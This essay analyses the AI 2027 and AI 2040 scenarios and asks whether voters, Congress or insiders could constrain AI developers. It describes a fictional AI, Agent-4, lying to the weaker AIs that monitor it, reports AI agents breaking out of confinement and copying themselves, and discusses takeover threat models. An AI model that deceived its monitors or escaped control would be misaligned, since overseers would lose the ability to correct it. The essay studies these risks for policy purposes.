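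Buterin's case is stronger for the months before that. In July 2027 several American companies are selling AIs nearly as good as the one OpenBrain used for coding in January, and the public could use them to check OpenBrain's claims. The AI Futures Project itself suggests safeguards against people who use AI to seize power, such as open rules for how AIs choose their advice and wide access to the same capabilities. Both would be much easier to set up while several companies were still competing.

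A defensive tool only helps if someone acts on its warnings. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain's weaker AIs can still follow some of Agent-4's research, and they flag some of its lies as suspicious. The safety team writes urgent memos, but the company ignores them, as it has ignored earlier warnings.

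## What the scenarios imply about democratic leverage

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the public, Congress, OpenBrain's safety team, the Oversight Committee and the older AIs that watch Agent-4 all fail to stop it. The public has to fail in any takeover story, so its failure here is weak evidence that *AI 2027* reflects a belief that voters are powerless in general.

### Five safeguards that all fail

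A writer might believe that five independent safeguards, including public pressure, each have a 40 percent chance of preventing an AI takeover. All five would fail in 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, of the futures she considers possible, so she would think a takeover unlikely. But if she wrote a takeover story, she would have to set it in that 8 percent, where public pressure always fails. A writer who gave public pressure only a 1 percent chance of working would also have to show it failing.

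Real safeguards probably aren't independent, because a fast enough takeoff weakens all of them at once. If half of possible futures are fast, and each of five safeguards works 10 percent of the time in those and 70 percent of the time in slow ones, each still works 40 percent of the time on average. But all five fail together in about 30 percent of futures, and over 99 percent of those are fast. The scenario's writer will almost certainly set her takeover in a fast future, where public pressure rarely works, even though she thinks it usually works in a slow one.

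Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a website about law and national security, in August 2026 that his team instead worked forward from the present, choosing the most likely continuation at each moment. This method has its own bias. If each safeguard works 40 percent of the time, failure is the likelier result at each of the five points, so a writer who always picks the likelier result will describe a takeover she considers only 8 percent likely. The race ending therefore suggests that the team gave public pressure less than an even chance of stopping OpenBrain in late 2027, but it doesn't show whether they had 45 percent or 1 percent in mind.

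The slowdown ending is better evidence. The AI Futures Project wrote it to show a more hopeful outcome, so the team could have given the public a larger part by having a statute, a court order or an election stop OpenBrain. Instead, two members of the Oversight Committee change their votes, partly under public pressure, and the presidential election comes seven months after OpenBrain has built a superintelligence. A small committee decides in both endings, so the team probably believes that only a few people could decide by then. The slowdown isn't a recommendation, so it doesn't show how the team would like such decisions to be made.

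What its members have said outside the story is more useful still.

### Ten people on the inside

On April 8, 2025, five days after the scenario came out, Alexander published what he had learned from working on it as *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Under the heading "Ten people on the inside", he wrote that if AI moves as fast as in the scenario, there won't be time for a grassroots safety campaign or even safety legislation. In that case, he wrote, safety will depend on the company's leaders, its alignment team, and ordinary employees, who can grumble or revolt if the company behaves irresponsibly. National security officials could also object, but he doesn't expect them to.

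For this reason, when campaigners were urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, Alexander was tempted to urge the opposite, except perhaps for researchers brilliant enough to speed up the technology a lot. He warned readers that he hadn't checked the idea with experts.

The post gives his own opinions, which the rest of the team doesn't necessarily share, and they assume a takeoff of about a year. He doesn't claim that grassroots campaigns fail in general, although he mentions "the usual scattered ineffectual protests" in passing. He also wants more people to be involved. If companies published their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, the number of people checking their plans would rise from tens to hundreds. He adds that companies might have to be forced to publish them. Legislators could require this if they acted before the takeoff began,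 so his view of the insiders still leaves a role for democratic politics.

Employees have since used some of this influence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 people at AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging because the companies had until recently planned to go as fast as they could. The signatories were asking for the state to have more power over their employers, and a government can act on that request more easily if voters already want the same thing.

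In a comment under the AI Futures Project's post of advice for readers, Nathan Metzger, a volunteer with the protest group PauseAI, suggested adding activism to the list of things to do outside work. He had lobbied state and federal officials and organized a protest while keeping an unrelated day job, and his representative's office told him that his repeated calls and emails had made it more aware of AI risk. Another reader replied that activism over the past 20 years had been at least as likely to make things worse as to improve them. A third thought that regulation would fail without Donald Trump's support, and probably without JD Vance's, so the question was who could convince them. Metzger's evidence is thin, since an office may well say something kind to everyone who keeps calling, but his calls took little effort.

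### A plan that needs a wise president

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the recommended policy is called Plan A. Since the writers could choose what the government does, the scenario shows what they think a good outcome would require from politics.

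According to Kokotajlo's account to Lawfare, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which helps a little but leaves the companies racing. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. He isn't confident of this, but he expects that even if current trends slow down, AI companies may be spending more on datacenters than the US spends on its military, which would be hard for candidates to ignore. The candidates debate five plans:

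| Plan | What the US does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible (the default) |
| C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slower pace that each side can verify |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut development down |

Voters in the story make AI the main election issue and choose while there is still time. The story doesn't reveal who wins, only that the winner carries out the plan he or she campaigned for. Voters therefore matter much more than in *AI 2027*, where the election comes too late and no candidate offers to stop.

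The new scenario assumes the rest of its political support. Alexander, who wrote a little of it but isn't listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. Several frightening new models, like Mythos in 2026, convince the government that it has lost control of the situation, and a "wise statesman president" then proposes the deal to China. In the 2030s, the will for further reforms comes from AI forecasters so trustworthy that voters, politicians and the media rely on their advice. Alexander calls this the team's "excuse" and says readers could be forgiven for some skepticism.

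He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people use whatever plan is ready. The proposal therefore depends more on a frightened government than on a large movement. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would actually be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not ...".

In the Lawfare interview, the host, Kevin Frazier, mentioned that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the probability of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and had cut his estimate for the default race from 30 to 20 percent. So Kokotajlo thinks the government will probably do something other than let the companies race, which suggests that he doesn't consider politics hopeless. But he also thinks Plan A probably won't happen.

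Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks it should have included serious domestic regulation first. He said there is a lot of demand for regulation in the US whatever China does, and that good domestic regulation would make the deal easier to reach. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President rejects a popular pause because of China.

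The main check on developers in Plan A is public disclosure. All new AI training would take place in datacenters with inspectors from several countries, and the companies would publish what they did there, though not the finished models' weights. Ordinary use of AI would stay as private as it is now. Kokotajlo doesn't want to rely on a regulator alone, because the few people who run it may lack expertise or come to favor a company. He also asked how the Supreme Court could tell whether a president was using AI unconstitutionally if it didn't know how the AIs were trained or what they were doing. Disclosure would end the secrecy that keeps Americans ignorant of Agent-4 until October 2027, and Congress and the courts could learn about such systems without waiting for a whistleblower.

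Alexander's readers objected to the political premise. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called it so far-fetched that smaller problems didn't matter. The commenter argued that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, so the deal would need a right-wing president with firm support from his own side and at least a little trust from the left, all within three or four years. That is a reasonable objection to Plan A as a forecast, but the plan is meant to work out what a willing president should do.

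Another reader, who doubts that superintelligence is near, promised to support international limits if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 percent, put more than 20 percent of people out of work, or posed a proven security threat far worse than Mythos. People like him could make Plan A popular, but perhaps too late. When the memo leaks in *AI 2027*, unemployment has barely risen, so his condition on jobs would still be far from met. His condition on security might be met sooner. One of his examples was an AI that broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself elsewhere, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in the month he wrote.

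### Do the stories underrate an angry public?

The public's weakness in *AI 2027* can be read as realism about concentrated power. On this reading, when a model makes years of progress in a month, the people who matter are those with access to it that month. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power second among the dangers of superintelligence, after loss of control. He told Lawfare that even ten AI companies wouldn't be safe if all of them were in one country, because its government could nationalize them and leave one man in control of every AI. Actual events give this reading some support, since in 2026 a few phone calls delayed a testing order that most voters wanted, and OpenAI's pauses were the company's own decision.

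McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, expects voters to have much more effect. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, though he concedes that this will seem absurd to most Americans, since AI didn't matter in the 2024 election. He argues that if the abilities of the best models keep doubling every four months, they will be about 250 times greater by the election than when he wrote. He expects AI to have eliminated jobs and made surveillance cheap by then, and he argues that voters who have lost their livelihoods won't care that productivity is rising. He concludes that near-zero federal regulation can't last under this pressure.

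McGuire's number is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what a model 250 times more capable would do to employment, and the 2026 polls don't yet show the surge he expects. Even if he is right about the backlash, it might not stop a company like OpenBrain. He also calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. He expects, and wants, something in between: government tests before a model's release, limits on surveillance, income support for displaced workers, and tighter controls on technology exports to China. OpenBrain could accept all of these and keep using Agent-4 internally. The income support would resemble what the White House offers in the scenario.

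McGuire also worries that if Congress waits too long, it will respond to a crisis with a hasty law that fails to protect people and damages American companies. Alexander expects the same kind of crisis but hopes to use it. They differ mostly in that Alexander's team has prepared a plan for the crisis, while McGuire wants Congress to act before it happens.

A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement went further than McGuire and argued that the AI Futures Project underrates what angry voters could get. The reader argued that if AI is the biggest issue in 2028 and candidates compete to offer dramatic solutions, the simplest one, a government takeover of the companies, should win. The reader noted that the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations provide a legal basis, and that the US once banned alcohol. But a takeover wouldn't necessarily slow AI development. In *AI 2027* the government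 takes two steps toward one, first by taking a share in running OpenBrain and later by selling it the other companies' computing power, and the race continues both times. A state-owned OpenBrain might also be more determined to beat China than a private one.

Some people who worry about AI risk put most of their hope in the 2028 presidential primaries. They argue that a president can restrain AI companies without waiting for Congress, that opinion can change as abruptly as it did when Covid arrived, and that the likely candidates still have time to learn about AI. They think a candidate only needs to be worried enough to hire experts. Others reply that hardly anyone votes in a primary because of AI, and that a candidate who made safety a campaign theme might turn it into a partisan issue.

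Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that Democrats considering a 2028 presidential run were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, while midterm candidates of both parties had been quicker to support pausing datacenters. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the Democrats' avoidance a strategic error and asked what would happen if Vance became the first major candidate, apart from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to support a moratorium on datacenters. If both parties began competing for voters who want a pause, whether one happened would no longer depend on which party won.

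This strategy could fail because of timing. In the race ending, humans have probably lost control before anyone votes in a primary. If events move at 65 to 75 percent of the story's pace, the last month in which people could keep control would be between about December 2028 and June 2029. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, and would have at most five months to act. At Plan A's slower pace, with superintelligence due in 2030, a president who had campaigned on the issue would have at least a year.

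### What the Vice President took from the story

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon afterwards, Vance told Douthat that he had read the forecast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

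Critics of *AI 2027* think this answer shows the story backfiring. *AI 2027* claims only to predict, but many readers treat it as a recommendation. Its thriller plot about spies and a shrinking lead makes China seem the main danger, and the only AI that ends up obeying its makers is American. A hurried official could conclude that keeping AI safe and beating China are the same task, and that the US should therefore race.

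The story's defenders answer that the plot shows a country doesn't get to control a powerful AI just by building it first. In the first ending, OpenBrain wins the race and its AI kills nearly everyone. China's AI is misaligned in both endings because China didn't slow down. The defenders also see Vance's answer as progress. Washington has treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, but the Vice President was willing to consider a pause because of something an AI might do.

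Both sides draw strong conclusions from one interview. Vance could easily have held the same view of China without reading *AI 2027*. His answer does show that a reader can understand the danger of losing control of AI and still find the race argument decisive, as the scenario's President does.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Kokotajlo's project unintentionally reinforces the idea of a race with China. He thinks it should say instead that nobody can win a race whose winner loses control of the AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team writes about the race because policymakers already think in those terms, but he added that Ngo might be right. The choice also has a democratic drawback, because voters want rules for many reasons unrelated to China, and a text aimed at Washington gives them few arguments to use.

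The story could also make people fatalistic. Someone who reads that 10,000 marchers achieve nothing may decide not to march, and a legislator who reads that Congress is too slow may not bother with a bill. Alexander admits that he spent a year or two in something like despair before Plan A gave him hope. No study seems to have measured how the story affects readers' willingness to act, and it may well have made some of them more willing. If enough people did act on it, the prediction of a weak public would be wrong partly because the team had published it.

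### When nobody needs the voters' work

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different way for citizens to lose influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument needs no misaligned AI that plots against people, and no sudden leap to superintelligence. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of explicit controls such as votes and purchases, and partly because they can't function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
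2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at these jobs, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them, and the explicit controls weaken as well.
4. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they win let them use more AI.

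Tax revenue shows how much a state still depends on its people. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, supplied over four fifths of US federal revenue, so the government can't let most people stop working. If nearly all its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have to worry far more about upsetting those companies. Strikes would also have less effect if AI did most of the work. When people do 90 percent of the work in an economy, a strike by a tenth of them cuts output by about 9 percent. If people did only 10 percent of the work, the same strike would cut output by about 1 percent.

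If a bus driver who wants AI development to slow down is outvoted, or the President ignores her, she can try again at the next election, and the state still needs her taxes and her work in the meantime. If an AI has deceived her, she may no longer want a slowdown, and she can't correct this until she finds out. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a third situation, in which she knows what the companies are doing, most people agree with her, and nobody has manipulated them, but the government loses nothing by ignoring them. Neither better information nor a more persuasive campaign would help her then.

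Kokotajlo told the podcast host Rodriguez, in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If one to five companies lead, and each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds get to decide almost everything.

The public in *AI 2027* fails to constrain AI developers before it loses its economic leverage, so that loss can't explain the failure. When the memo leaks in October 2027, most Americans who want a job still have one, and they could shut down the economy with a general strike. They don't, probably because too few of them consider AI their top issue and they don't agree on what to demand. They have lost most of this power by mid-2028, after humans have already lost control of the AI.

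In a slower future, voters would have several elections in which to act, but the bargaining power behind their votes would shrink with each one. *A History of the Future*, in which young lawyers never get hired, is closer to this case. People who want limits on AI developers would therefore do better to demand them while companies and governments still depend on voters' work.

The evidence that a state needs its citizens' labor to remain democratic is mixed. Some of the best evidence comes from oil, which gives governments money without much work from their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing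 oil wealth generally didn't make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also cast doubt on the claim, since they mostly don't work but are among the most powerful voters in rich democracies.

But pensioners depend on a state that other people's work pays for, and on police officers and soldiers who would refuse to help a government cancel an election. In August 1991, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Oil wealth and aging populations have never freed governments from the risk of such refusals, but an army of obedient AIs would. The historical cases therefore probably make democracy look safer than it would be under full automation.

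Plan A would test the argument of Kulveit and colleagues almost completely, because it deliberately automates most work. By the mid-2030s, about 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People who depend on a government payment are in a weak position if the government decides to stop it. The AI Futures Project tries to protect them by spreading advanced AI across many companies and countries and keeping the training of that AI public, so that no single leader could use it against everyone else unnoticed.

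Around 2040, the US and China give AIs control of their nuclear weapons, once both governments are very sure the AIs are aligned. Elected politicians still make ordinary policy. If a leader attempts a coup, an AI refuses to cooperate, as the soldiers did in Moscow.
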